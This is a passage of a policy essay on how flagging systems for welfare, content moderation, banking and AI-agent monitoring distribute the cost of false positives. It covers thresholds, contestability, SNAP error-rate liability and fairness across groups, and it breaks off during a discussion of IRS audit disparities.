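# Designing AI flagging systems so that false positives fall on parties able to contest them

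## What a wrong flag costs and who can contest it

Governments, online platforms, banks and companies that deploy AI use automated systems to find the few cases, among very many, that may break a rule. A welfare agency compares benefit claims with tax records, a platform scans posts for forbidden material, and a bank scores payments for signs of fraud. A company that lets an AI agent (a program built on a language model that can run code, send messages or spend money) work for its users may have a second program monitor the agent's actions. A flag is an automated signal from such a system that a person, payment, post or action may break a rule. The flagger is the organisation that runs the system and acts on its flags.

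A false positive, or wrong flag, is a flag on someone or something that broke no rule. A false negative is a breach that the system misses. A missed breach can harm others, such as a customer whose savings a fraudster empties, but it often hurts the flagger's own finances or reputation too. A wrong flag falls first on the person flagged, who loses a payment or an account and then has to act to fix it. The system's design can shift that burden to someone else. How much this matters depends on how many wrong flags there are and how well the people who receive them can get them reversed.

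### Why most flags can be wrong

A hypothetical welfare agency has 100,000 claimants, 2% of whom are ineligible. Its system catches 80% of the ineligible claimants and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Eligible | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the system flags, here 5%. Yet 4,900 of the 6,500 flags, or 75%, are wrong. The agency can truthfully announce that its system leaves 95% of honest claimants alone, even though about three in four of the flagged files a caseworker opens belong to honest claimants.

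In general, if *b* is the share of cases that break the rule, *t* the share of breaches the system catches and *f* the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are wrong = *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *tb*].

The share of flags that are wrong depends mostly on *b*. If only 0.2% of claimants were ineligible, the same system would make 160 right flags and 4,990 wrong ones, so 97% would be wrong. If 10% were ineligible, 36% would be wrong. Lowering the false positive rate also helps. At the original 2%, cutting it from 5% to 1% would leave 980 wrong flags, or 38% of all flags.

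The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy without considering how rare the thing it looks for is. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) applies this to the mass screening of travellers, where even an extremely accurate system is bound to produce many false positives. The passengers in its experiment found surprisingly high rates of wrong flags acceptable, but they were judging short invented scenarios, which is less of a burden than being stopped at a border.

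A flagging system can be worth using even if a high share of its flags are wrong. A caseworker who opened files at random would find an ineligible claimant one time in fifty, and the flags raise that to about one in four. The harm from a wrong flag comes from what the flagger does next. If someone only reads the file, the 4,900 eligible claimants may never notice.

### What the error costs

The flagger often puts a hold on the payment, account, post or action while it checks the flag. Suppose the agency above pays $1,000 a month and holds every flagged claim for two months. It then withholds $3.2 million from ineligible people and $9.8 million from eligible ones. If it later pays all the arrears, it loses little beyond staff time on the wrong flags, but the eligible claimants have still gone two months without the money. Many households don't have the savings for that. The US Federal Reserve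 (2026) reported that 63% of American adults would cover a $400 emergency expense with cash or its equivalent, which leaves 37% who would not. People on means-tested benefits are presumably worse placed than adults overall.

Flagged people have to do the work of contesting the flag, on top of what they lose during the hold. Christensen, Aarøe and colleagues (2019), in *Human Capital and Administrative Burden*, divide the burden of dealing with the state into learning costs (finding out the rules), compliance costs (the time, effort and money needed to meet demands) and psychological costs such as stigma, stress and loss of autonomy. They mainly had ordinary benefit applications in mind, but the same division applies to contesting a flag. Even a claimant who gets the flag overturned has had to work out what the agency suspected, find the payslips to rebut it, and live with the suspicion in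 the meantime.

The flagged party loses more if the flag stands: the benefit ends or turns into a debt, the bank closes the account, the post stays down, or the agent's task stays undone. If one in five of the 4,900 eligible claimants never answered the agency's letter, and the agency treated silence as an admission, 980 people would lose money they were entitled to even though no one had ruled against them on the facts.

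The same error harms some people more than others. Lopez (2024), in *More than the Sum of its Parts*, distinguishes a person's dependence on a state body for something they badly need (the "vertical" dimension) from their disadvantage relative to other members of society (the "horizontal" dimension). Lopez argues that each makes the other worse, so a faulty system that merely annoys one person can do severe injustice to another. Lopez applies this philosophical framework to four case studies but doesn't quantify the difference. The framework explains why the number of wrong flags is a poor measure of the harm they do.

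### What it takes to contest a flag

A party can contest a flag if it has what it needs to get a wrong one reversed. Scholars of explainable AI often argue that automated decisions should be explained so that people can contest them, but *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) observes that few have specified what an explanation must contain to make that possible. It adds that even a good explanation is not enough on its own, because contesting also depends on background conditions such as legal guardrails. To contest a flag, a person needs notice, reasons, knowledge, time, money to live on, and help.

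People need notice first, because they can't appeal a flag they don't know about. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls for plain-language notice of rights, clear rules on who may contest, and easy filing. People also need specific reasons, which are harder to get. A person can rebut "your employer reported wages for March" but not "suspicious activity." A general account of why the system is sound isn't enough either. *Counterfactual Explanations* points out that the information that justifies using a model on a whole population may differ greatly from what one person needs to understand and use a decision about themselves. When an official makes the decision with a model's recommendation in hand, the person also needs to know how the official weighed that recommendation.

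Flaggers have little reason to volunteer any of this. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) notes that decision makers often gain nothing by giving people evidence to use against them. It gives the example of a lender that refuses an applicant because of the default rate in the applicant's neighbourhood. That refusal is worth disputing, but an applicant who never learns the reason for it won't know that. Some flaggers actively resist disclosure, as when the state of Idaho called its formula for disability-care budgets a trade secret.

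Knowledge means knowing which rule applies, which document would settle the point and where to send it. Time means hours free from work or caring before the deadline, and also stamina, because the other side can wait. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, analysed 43 real disputes over AI systems and found that organisations commonly responded to challenges by denying responsibility, playing down the harm, restricting who could complain or conceding slowly. Even when denial eventually failed, it caused delay, because it left challengers, many of whom had few resources, to prove the harm. The Idaho dispute ran for fourteen years. Pi and colleagues drew their cases from press coverage, academic studies and a public database of AI incidents, so they included only disputes that someone had managed to get noticed. Because people who gave up after the first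 letter are missing, the study probably makes contesting AI systems look easier than it is.

People need money to live on while they wait for the right answer, or they have to take whatever ends the hold soonest. The last condition is representation, or at least help from someone with experience of appeals. There is some evidence from a related problem that help works. Christensen and colleagues report that the "navigators" whom the US Affordable Care Act paid to guide people through buying health insurance raised enrolment, especially among low-income people, minorities and immigrants. Filling in an application is easier than answering an accusation, so the size of that effect is weak evidence of how much help would matter in appeals against flags.

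A person generally needs all six at once. For example, a free lawyer can't help someone who never got the letter, and even a clear letter does little for someone who can't pay the rent until the hearing.

### Repeat players and one-shotters

Even a flagged person with time, money and a lawyer faces an opponent who has handled such disputes before. The standard account of why this matters is the law professor Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), which sorts the parties to legal disputes by how often they litigate. A one-shotter, such as the spouse in a divorce or the victim of a car accident, rarely litigates. A repeat player, such as an insurer or a prosecutor, fights many similar cases, has little at stake in any one of them and has the resources to pursue its long-term interests. Galanter counted claims before court-like agencies as litigation, along with the threats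 and bargaining around them, and listed "Welfare Client v. Agency" among the contests between a one-shotter and a repeat player.

He listed nine advantages that repeat players have. Several come from experience. Repeat players write the form contract and build the record before any dispute arises, have specialists on hand, know the clerks, and have a reputation as bargainers that makes their threats believable. Another comes from volume. A repeat player can lose some cases and still come out ahead over the series, while a person with everything at stake must guard against the worst outcome. The rest concern the rules. A repeat player can lobby for better ones, settle the cases that might set a bad precedent, and fight the ones that might set a good one. It can also tell which rule changes will matter in practice, and spend money to see that the favourable ones take hold.

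Most of this also applies to flags. The flagger writes the terms of service, chooses what to log and sees the outcome of every appeal, while the flagged person sees only their own. It can also concede to people who contest their flags well and leave the system unchanged. Pi and colleagues found that Arkansas officials did this in a dispute over an algorithm that set home-care hours, making exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting changes to the algorithm. Ananny (2022), in *Seeing Like an Algorithmic Error*, makes a related distinction between treating a mistake as a quirk to fix in private and treating it as a public problem with shared consequences. When one-shotters settle individually, the mistake remains a quirk fixed in private.

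Handling many cases also makes a party better able to absorb losses, and this is the stronger argument for shifting costs to it. The agency in the example could budget for 4,900 wrong flags a year as a fairly predictable expense, while each of those flags would be an emergency for the claimant involved.

Galanter presented the argument as conjecture, and its categories don't fit every case. Repeat players are not always the "haves" (he mentions the destitute alcoholic whom the courts see again and again), and welfare claimants are not pure one-shotters, because they depend on the same office every month for their cheque. That dependence probably makes things worse for them, because it removes the one bargaining advantage Galanter thought one-shotters had, the freedom to fight hard without fear of reprisal next time.

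Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer, in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* (1999), called Galanter's article perhaps the most widely cited in law-and-society research. The figures fit its theory but don't prove it. Galanter cited a sample of 7,900 civil cases in three cities in which businesses and government bodies won more and lost less than individuals did. Farole, in *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* (1999), summarized later American research as showing that governments have generally done better than businesses, and businesses better than individuals. But a party that settles its weak cases will win more of the rest, whether or not it has any advantage in court.

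### Who finds the paperwork hardest

Galanter's theory concerns positions and doesn't cover much about how one claimant differs from another, which research on administrative burden does address. Christensen and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which poverty, illness and old age make people more likely to need the state and also weaken the planning, memory and self-control that dealing with it requires. This is close to the opposite of what some economists have argued, that hassle can be useful because people who really need a benefit will put up with more of it. If that held for flags, those who let a wrong flag stand would mostly be people who could spare the money. Christensen and colleagues cite, among other studies, a natural experiment in which Deshpande and Li found that applications from eligible people fell when US Social Security offices closed, most of all among people with moderately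 severe disabilities, less education and relatively low incomes.

*Health in citizen-state interactions* (Bell, Christensen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether students with health problems were more likely to lose a grant. Among 1,609 students enrolled in an Oklahoma scholarship scheme for low-income families, about 11% later lost theirs. The risk was roughly 5 percentage points higher for students with chronic pain or an attention disorder, and 8 points higher for those with three or more of the health problems studied than for those with none. Anxiety and depression made no clear difference after accounting for the other conditions. *Health Characteristics of Adults Unable to Complete Medicaid Renewal* (Soni and Blackburn, 2025) used a national survey to study Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. People who had tried to renew but could not complete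 the process were more likely than current enrollees to report high anxiety (by 3.3 points, against a base of 20.5%) and often not having enough to eat (by 3.6 points, against 7.1%).

Both studies are observational. In the Medicaid case some of the anxiety may well be a result of losing the insurance.

The evidence for the psychology behind the catch-22 is weaker than the evidence for the pattern it is meant to explain. One popular theory is that scarcity focuses attention on the immediate shortage and away from everything else. *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity* (tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan, 2026) reanalysed the 2012 game experiments that gave the theory most of its direct support, and found that the structure of the games explained the results better. It is also unsettled whether money worries reduce mental capacity more generally. In *Scarcity,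 cognition, and health decision-making* (2026), prompting rural Chinese participants to think about urgent expenses lowered their scores on a reasoning test from 61.5% to 54.6% in Yunnan but made no difference in Shaanxi. These doubts don't undo the findings on who loses the grant or fails to renew, but a designer should be wary of attributing an unanswered letter to poverty's supposed effects on the mind when a missed delivery or a double shift would explain it equally well.

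### The parties in four fields

A flag usually involves parties other than the flagger and the flagged person, such as whoever supplied the data, made the complaint, sold the software or was the other party to the payment. One of them may be better able to answer a question or absorb a loss than the flagged person.

| Field | Who flags | Who is flagged | Who else could carry the error | What a hold stops |
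|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare fraud detection | Benefit agency | Claimant | Employer or public body that supplied the data; software vendor; the public budget | Benefit payments |
| Content moderation | Platform | User who posted | Person or company that complained; supplier of the detection tool | A post's visibility, or use of the account |
| Holds on money and credit | Bank, payment firm or lender | Customer or applicant | The bank at the other end of the payment; merchant; credit bureau that supplied the data | A transfer, access to an account, or a loan |
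| AI-agent monitors | Company that deploys the agent | The agent's action, and through it the user whose task stops | Developer of the model; supplier of the monitor | A single step, such as a payment, a deletion or a change to code |

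## Setting the threshold when the same error costs some people more

Most flagging systems produce a score, which the flagger can turn into an estimated probability that a case breaks a rule. The flagger then chooses a threshold, the probability above which it acts. Lowering the threshold catches more breaches but also flags more innocent people, so the right choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

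### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability that a case is a breach, *W* the cost of a wrong flag, and *M* the cost of a miss, meaning the loss that acting would have prevented. If the flagger acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of error is (1 − *p*)*W*. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *pM*. Acting is the cheaper choice when

(1 − *p*)*W* < *pM*, which rearranges to *p* > *W*/(*W* + *M*).

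If the two mistakes do equal harm, the threshold is 50%. If a wrong flag does three times as much harm as a miss, the threshold is 75%. The hypothetical welfare agency's flags were right about one time in four, so on average they would justify a hold only if wrongly holding an eligible claimant's money did less than about a third as much harm as missing an ineligible claimant.

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, derives a more general version of this rule for decisions about detaining defendants before trial and acknowledges its limits. The rule assumes that the decision-maker is neutral about risk and that all the harms can go on one scale, which is doubtful when one of them violates someone's rights. But any flagging system that acts above some score implicitly weighs the two mistakes against each other. Even if nobody at a bank chose that ratio, freezing accounts at a 5% probability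 of fraud treats a missed fraud as 19 times as bad as a wrong freeze.

The rule also needs calibrated scores, meaning that 60% of the cases scored at 60% are breaches. Long imagines a score that corresponds to an 80% chance of another arrest for white defendants but only 60% for black defendants. A judge who detains everyone with that score will wrongly detain 20% of the white defendants and 40% of the black defendants, and so has in effect set a lower threshold for black defendants without knowing it.

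### Adding the chance that nobody contests

The cost of a wrong flag depends on what the flagged person can do about it. Let *H* be the loss during the hold, *a* the chance that the person contests, *K* the cost of contesting, *s* the chance that a valid challenge succeeds, and *D* the loss if the error stands. Everyone wrongly flagged loses *H*. A fraction *a* of them also pay *K*. The flagger reverses the error only if the person contests and wins, which has probability *as*, so the error stands with probability 1 − *as*. Adding these up gives

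*W* = *H* + *aK* + (1 − *as*)*D*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that *H* is $200, *K* is $100, *D* is $2,000 and a miss costs $500. A family contests 50% of the time and wins 90% of valid challenges, while a firm contests 95% of the time and wins 95%.

| | Family | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss during the hold | $200 | $200 |
| Expected cost of contesting | $50 | $95 |
| Expected loss from errors that stand | $1,100 | $195 |
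| Total cost of a wrong flag (*W*) | $1,350 | $490 |
| Threshold | 73% | 49% |

The example gives both parties the same dollar losses, so the whole gap comes from *a* and *s*. In practice, $200 matters more to a family living on benefits than to most firms, which would widen the gap. If a case has a 60% chance of being a breach, the flagger should hold the firm's money but not the family's.

People who can't easily contest a flag don't always need a high threshold. If the flag concerned a transfer that might empty someone's savings and a miss cost $10,000, the family's threshold would fall to 12%.

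### When the flagger counts only its own costs

Suppose the flagger ignores the family's losses and counts only the $25 it spends handling a wrong flag. Its threshold becomes 25/525, or about 5%. If it flags ten families whose cases each have a 10% chance of being a breach, it expects to prevent one loss of $500 and spend $225 on nine wrong flags. Flagging therefore looks worthwhile to the flagger, even though the nine innocent families lose $12,150 between them.

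One-sided liability penalises the flagger for missed breaches but not for wrong flags, or the reverse. Either version skews the threshold, even in a well-run organisation. A platform that faces penalties for leaving up illegal posts but none for taking down lawful ones has a reason to remove too much. A flagger penalised for every wrong flag but never for a miss would do best not to flag anything.

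Charging the flagger for wrong flags would correct its threshold, but the charge has to cover errors that nobody contests, because liability that depends on successful appeals is weakest where people appeal least. In the example, a charge of $1,325 for every wrong flag would raise the flagger's cost to the full $1,350 and its threshold to 73%. If the flagger paid only when a family won a challenge, it would pay for 45% of wrong flags, and its threshold would reach only 55%.

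Outsiders rarely see what threshold a flagger uses or why. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) treat the organisation making the decisions as an agent that serves its own interests at the expense of its principal, the public. Organisations usually defend secrecy by saying that people would game a system they understood, or that its design is a trade secret. Cofone and Strandburg don't dismiss these concerns, but they argue against accepting them at face value, because secrecy also hides bias and poor work. They propose starting with the error profile, the pattern of errors across outcomes and groups, which an organisation can publish without helping cheats or competitors. If the profile were strongly lopsided, the organisation would be presumed to owe further disclosure unless it could show otherwise. Disclosure could also be partial, with different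 audiences receiving different information.

The presumption has to be rebuttable, because a good threshold often produces many more errors of one kind than the other. A flagger that used a 73% threshold for families would rightly miss many breaches and make few wrong flags. The most useful rebuttal would be the flagger's own estimates of *W* and *M*, since an agency that had left claimants' losses out of them would have to disclose the omission. The proposal also depends on which errors the flagger measures, and an official error rate can leave out the errors that matter most.

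### One-sided liability in US food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helped 42.4 million Americans buy food in fiscal 2025. States decide who qualifies and how much each household gets, while the federal government pays for the benefits. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 requires states with high payment error rates to pay part of the benefit costs starting in October 2027.

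Corinth (2026), in *Paying for Payment Errors*, sets out how the rate works. Auditors check a sample of households that receive SNAP. They add up the overpayments and underpayments, ignoring differences of $58 a month or less for eligible households, and divide the total by all the benefits paid. From fiscal 2030, after some transitional exceptions, the charge will follow this scale:

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
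|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to under 8% | 5% |
| 8% to under 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

The sums are large. California households received $12.6 billion in 2025, so a 15% share would cost the state $1.9 billion a year.

Wrongful refusals don't count toward SNAP's payment error rate. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026) confirm this in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, as does APHSA, the state agencies' own association, in *What to Know About the SNAP PER* (2026). The anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) gives the example of a state that issues $10 million in benefits, including $200,000 to ineligible households and $300,000 in overpayments to eligible ones, and underpays others by $100,000. Its error rate is 6%. The rate would still be 6% if the state had also wrongly refused households another $500,000. Counting those refusals as errors would raise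 the rate to about 10.5% of the benefits paid or wrongly refused, and would raise the state's share of costs from 5% to 15%.

The federal government measures wrongful refusals separately. USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* describes a second rate that covers mistakes in denying, suspending or ending benefits, but this rate does not affect the new charge. It can also miss some wrongful refusals. In a June explainer, FRAC (2026) points out that if an applicant can't reach a caseworker for the required interview, the state can record a proper denial for "failure to complete interview."

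The charge is one-sided only when a state refuses a household or drops it. States are also liable for underpaying the households they keep, and Corinth shows that an underpayment raises the error rate more than an equal overpayment. If a state had a single household entitled to $300, overpaying it by $100 would give an error rate of 100/400, or 25%, while underpaying it by $100 would give 100/200, or 50%.

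Corinth also points out that states gain from enrolling people whose circumstances are easy to verify, contrary to the common claim that states always gain by refusing people. Adding a household lowers a state's error rate if the household's expected error, as a share of its benefit, is below the state's current rate.

This condition implies a threshold. Suppose the only doubt about a household is whether it is eligible at all. If it isn't, its entire benefit counts as an error, so its expected error share is the probability that it is ineligible. A state that cared only about its error rate would refuse any household whose probability of being ineligible was above that rate. At the national rate for fiscal 2025, which AEI's *SNAP’s New Cost Share Requirement Is a Blunt but Necessary Tool* (2026) gives as 10.62%, the threshold would be about 11%. The threshold would fall as the state's error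 rate fell, so a state with a 6% rate would gain by refusing a household that was 93% likely to be eligible. States have other duties and motives, and few would go that far. But the pressure to refuse falls on people with irregular hours, several employers or missing documents, who are often badly placed to contest a refusal.

The law's defenders reasonably argue that states had too little reason to prevent overpayments under the old arrangement, because states made the decisions while the federal government paid for the overpayments. States could, however, face penalties for persistently high error rates. AEI notes that the average error rate was 6.6% in 2017–2019, well below the latest figure. Both points support making states liable for overpayments, but neither is a reason to exempt them from liability for wrongful refusals.

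Sampling error adds to the pressure. Bauer and Schanzenbach calculate that the average standard error of a state's annual rate is about 1.1 percentage points, which is large compared with the 2-point width of the scale's middle bands. A state with a true rate of 5.5% would have roughly a one-in-three chance of measuring above 6% and owing money, so a cautious state would aim well below 6%. The older penalties, which remain in force, allow for sampling error by using the lower end of the confidence interval, but the new charge uses the central estimate.

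### What has happened since the law passed

The number of people receiving SNAP has fallen sharply, but researchers disagree about how much of this the charge explains. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Must Delay SNAP Cost Shift to Stanch SNAP Participation Losses* (2026) reports that about 5.5 million people lost SNAP in the year after the law passed, including about 2 million children, whom the law's new eligibility restrictions did not target. The Center, which opposes the charge, considers it the most likely reason that participation fell more than officially forecast, because many states have added paperwork and other requirements.

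Corinth tested a simple version of this explanation. If the charge caused the fall, the number of households on SNAP should have dropped most in states that could save the most by cutting their error rates. Between June 2025 and April 2026, it fell by an average of 10.3% in the states with the strongest incentive, 7.0% in states with error rates already below 6%, and 7.2% in states with rates so high that the law might delay their charges. Much of the gap came from Arizona, where the number of households halved. Excluding Arizona lowers the 10.3% to 9.0%, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant with or without it.

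Corinth's comparison can't detect an effect common to all states, and the states below 6% also had a reason to be strict, since they would owe money later if their rates rose. The Center attributes the gap between a forecast and the outcome to the charge, but the same law also expanded work requirements and changed other rules. Neither source counts the eligible households that states turned away, which is the figure needed to settle the question. Arizona did demand more documents and check incomes more often to get its error rate below 6%, so at least one state responded to the incentive as expected.

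Congress may delay the charge. In August 2026 a Senate committee rejected, by a single vote, a farm bill that included a one-year delay, because Democrats wanted two years, according to Koons (2026) in *Why the Farm Bill proposal failed in US Senate Ag committee*. In early December, *NGA Letter on SNAP Payment Error Rate Penalties* (National Governors Association, 2026) asked for a delay on behalf of the association and eight other bodies. Boccia and Turman (2026), in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, urged Congress to refuse, arguing that high-error states should not keep billing federal taxpayers for improper benefits. On 6 December the leaders of both agriculture committees released a bill that would postpone the charge to fiscal 2030, according to Higham (2026) in *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal*. Congress had not passed it as of 7 December.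 A delay alone would give states more time to reduce their errors, but they would still pay nothing for wrongful refusals once the charge began.

### Should false positive rates be equal across groups?

Setting thresholds by the harm that errors cause can conflict with a popular test of fairness, which requires that innocent people in every group face the same false positive rate. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica examined its use in a Florida county and found that, among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants as higher risk, but only 23.5% of white defendants. The company that makes COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of another arrest regardless of race.

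Both claims were correct. Long explains that when one group has a higher base rate (51% of black defendants in the county were arrested again, against 39% of white defendants), a calibrated score with a single threshold will produce a higher false positive rate in that group. A larger share of the group scores above the threshold, and a smaller share is not arrested again. Equalising the false positive rates means using different thresholds for people who are equally likely to be arrested again.

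Long argues that fairness gives no reason to equalise false positive rates between groups, using the example of a teacher who grades two sections of a course. In both sections, one in five of the teacher's B grades should have been an A. In the first section, 2 of the 20 students who deserve an A get a B, a false positive rate of 10%. In the second, 4 of the 10 students who deserve an A get a B, a rate of 40%. A wrongly graded student in the second section can complain about the error, but has no reason to wish they were in the first, because the teacher would have graded the same paper in the same way. Equalising the rates would mean raising grades in one section or lowering them in the other for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work.

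Equalising false positive rates could hurt the people it is meant to protect. Suppose that 2% of benefit claimants break the rules, compared with 10% of firms claiming a subsidy, and the agency uses one calibrated score and one threshold for both. The firms will usually have the higher false positive rate. The agency could equalise the rates by lowering the threshold for claimants, but this would flag more innocent claimants, who find it harder than firms to contest a flag.

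Long's alternative is to let thresholds differ only when the costs of errors differ. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, whom Long quotes, say that separate thresholds might be justified if detaining black defendants did more social harm than detaining white ones. Long goes further and says that such differences can sometimes require separate thresholds. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also warn that popular mathematical definitions of fairness generally can't fix biased data, but Long thinks that calibration against the right target, together with suitable thresholds, does help to prevent unfairness.

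I'd be misreading the grading example to conclude that false positive rates don't matter.

 

The example assumes that the teacher reads papers from both sections equally well. A score may be less informative about claimants with several casual jobs, because their honest records look erratic. They can then get more wrong flags even if the score is calibrated. Long accepts that people can object to a needlessly inaccurate process, and that a high false positive rate can itself do harm, for instance when wrong detentions accumulate in one community or increase prejudice against it. When this happens, *W* in the formula rises with the number of wrong flags, which supports a higher threshold for that group.

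### Different thresholds, or a cheaper error for everyone

Many people will still object to holding a firm's money and not a family's when both are equally likely to have broken a rule. One reply is that a single threshold isn't neutral either, because it imposes an expected loss of $1,350 on an innocent family and $490 on an innocent firm. That is a reasonable argument for separate thresholds, but they have other problems. The firm gets the lower threshold partly because it contests well, so it is penalized for its diligence. The system has data only on a group's average ability to contest, so it will misjudge a family with a lawyer or a one-person firm without one. Fraudsters would also have a reason to pose as families if families were harder to flag.

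Long asks whether a court could detain irritating people more readily because fewer people would miss them. Most people would say no, which suggests that a flagger shouldn't lower someone's threshold merely because others care less about the outcome.

The alternative is to reduce *W* itself. The table below keeps the same invented figures except for three changes. Payments continue during the check, so *H* is zero. Better notice and free help raise the family's chance of contesting from 50% to 90%. The flagger must confirm a breach before ending a benefit, which is assumed to prevent three-quarters of the losses from errors that would otherwise stand.

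| Change | Family: *W* and threshold | Firm: *W* and threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,350; 73% | $490; 49% |
| Payments continue during the check | $1,150; 70% | $290; 37% |
| Better notice and free help for families | $670; 57% | $490; 49% |
| Flagger confirms the breach first | $525; 51% | $344; 41% |
| All three | $185; 27% | $144; 22% |

With all three changes, the gap between the thresholds shrinks from 24 percentage points to 5. Both thresholds fall, so the flagger can pursue weaker suspicions and catch more breaches while doing less harm. But the changes cost money, because help and confirmation take staff time and continued payments also go to people who did break the rules. If a hold would have saved $200 of the $500 cost of a miss, acting on a flag now prevents only $300 of it, and the thresholds rise to 38% for the family and 32% for the firm.

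Once the gap is small, the flagger can use the family's threshold for everyone and avoid the objection about unequal treatment. Under the original figures, not flagging a firm with a 60% probability of a breach would add about $104 to the expected cost of error. After all three changes, if a miss still costs $500, not flagging a firm with a 25% probability would add about $17.

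## Choosing which party to question first

A flagger that tries to confirm a breach before acting can often choose whom to ask for evidence. Suppose a welfare agency suspects that a claimant worked in March without declaring the wages. The agency's own files may explain the discrepancy, for instance by showing that a caseworker typed the wrong month. The tax authority has payroll returns, the employer knows what it paid, the bank can see what arrived, and the claimant may still have the payslip. If the suspicion concerned a childcare subsidy, the nursery's attendance register might settle it before anyone wrote to the parents.

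Writing to the claimant first is the step most likely to hurt an innocent person, who may not understand the letter or may never receive it. Agencies are tempted to do it because a letter costs them almost nothing.

### Ranking the parties

The agency should start by identifying the fact in dispute, such as whether the claimant worked in March, and listing everyone who has evidence of it. For each party, it then estimates the burden of asking and the chance that the answer will close the case if the claimant is innocent. The burden includes the time spent answering and any loss that follows if the party doesn't answer.

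Suppose answering takes $50 worth of a claimant's time and effort, and one in five eligible claimants never answers and loses $2,000 in benefits. Asking an eligible claimant then costs 0.8 × $50 + 0.2 × $2,000 = $440 on average. These figures and the others below are invented.

| Party asked | Cost of asking | Chance that asking ends the case | Cost divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's own records | $2 | 30% | $7 |
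| Tax authority | $5 | 40% | $13 |
| Employer | $20 | 60% | $33 |
| Claimant | $440 | 100%, rightly or wrongly | $440 |

The last column gives the order. Let *c*₁ be the burden of questioning party 1 and *q*₁ the probability that doing so ends the case, with *c*₂ and *q*₂ defined the same way for party 2. The expected burden is *c*₁ + (1 − *q*₁)*c*₂ if party 1 goes first and *c*₂ + (1 − *q*₂)*c*₁ if party 2 does. Party 1 should therefore go first when *c*₁/*q*₁ < *c*₂/*q*₂.

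Questioning the parties in the table's order costs about $88 per eligible claimant, and only 17% of those claimants get a letter. These figures assume that failing to get an answer from one party doesn't change the chances of getting one from the next. Writing to the claimant first costs $440 per eligible claimant. An agency that counted only its own costs would still write to the claimant first, because the letter might cost it $1 and a search of its own records $2.

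The ranking depends on counting all the harm each question causes. An employer who is questioned learns that a worker claims benefits and is under suspicion, which could cost someone in an insecure job more than the benefit is worth. An employer who pays cash off the books also has a reason to lie. Sometimes only the claimant knows the answer, such as why a relative's money is in the account. If answering takes a two-minute phone call and there is no penalty for not answering, the claimant's $440 falls to a few dollars, and it makes sense to ask the claimant early.

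Before deciding against a claimant, the agency should show them what the other parties said, even if it questions the claimant last. Skipping the earlier steps can cause more trouble than it saves. In 2025, for example, the UK tax authority left out a payroll check before stopping child benefit for families it believed had emigrated.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The law professor Guido Calabresi made a related argument in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way to do this is to charge the loss to the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Suppose a $50 guard on a machine would prevent $500 of injuries, and workers could prevent them only by slowing down and losing $300 in wages. If the manufacturer has to pay for the injuries, it will fit the guard. In a 1972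 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test by assigning the loss to the party best placed to compare these costs and act on the comparison, so that a court doesn't have to compare them itself.

The flagger can usually prevent wrong flags with the least effort. For example, if a system confuses people who share a name, the flagger can fix the matching rule once, which takes less work than having each person contest a separate flag.

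The idea works less well when it has to cover both overpayments and false accusations. A claimant who could have reported a new job on time may be the party that can prevent an overpayment at the lowest cost, but that doesn't mean the same is true for a false accusation. A rule that holds claimants liable for both would remove the agency's reason to check its data.

Measuring everything in money also causes trouble. If a claimant's hour is worth $12 and a payroll clerk's is worth $30, it looks cheaper to have the claimant find the payslip, even though the claimant might lose the rent money by failing. Calabresi separated the number and severity of accidents from the "secondary" cost of leaving a loss with someone who can't bear it, and he accepted that reducing one can increase the other. A flagger should likewise treat its ability to absorb a loss as a separate reason to pay, which can apply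 even when it could not have prevented the error cheaply.

Nor does naming the cheapest avoider change anything unless that party actually pays.

### What the US tax agency looks for

The choice of which kind of breach to look for also affects who gets questioned. The best evidence comes from tax audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. It estimates that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although the agency doesn't record race.

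Elzayn and colleagues didn't know taxpayers' race, so they used each person's name and neighbourhood to calculate the probability that the person was Black. They measured the gap in two ways. One counted a return with a 70% probability as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer's return and 0.3 of someone else's, which tends to understate the gap. The other fitted a straight line relating audits to the probability, which tends to overstate it, partly because names and neighbourhoods also correlate with income. The researchers checked the direction of both biases against about 2.5 million North Carolina taxpayers whose self-reported race appeared in voter records. The true gap should lie between the two estimates, 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points.

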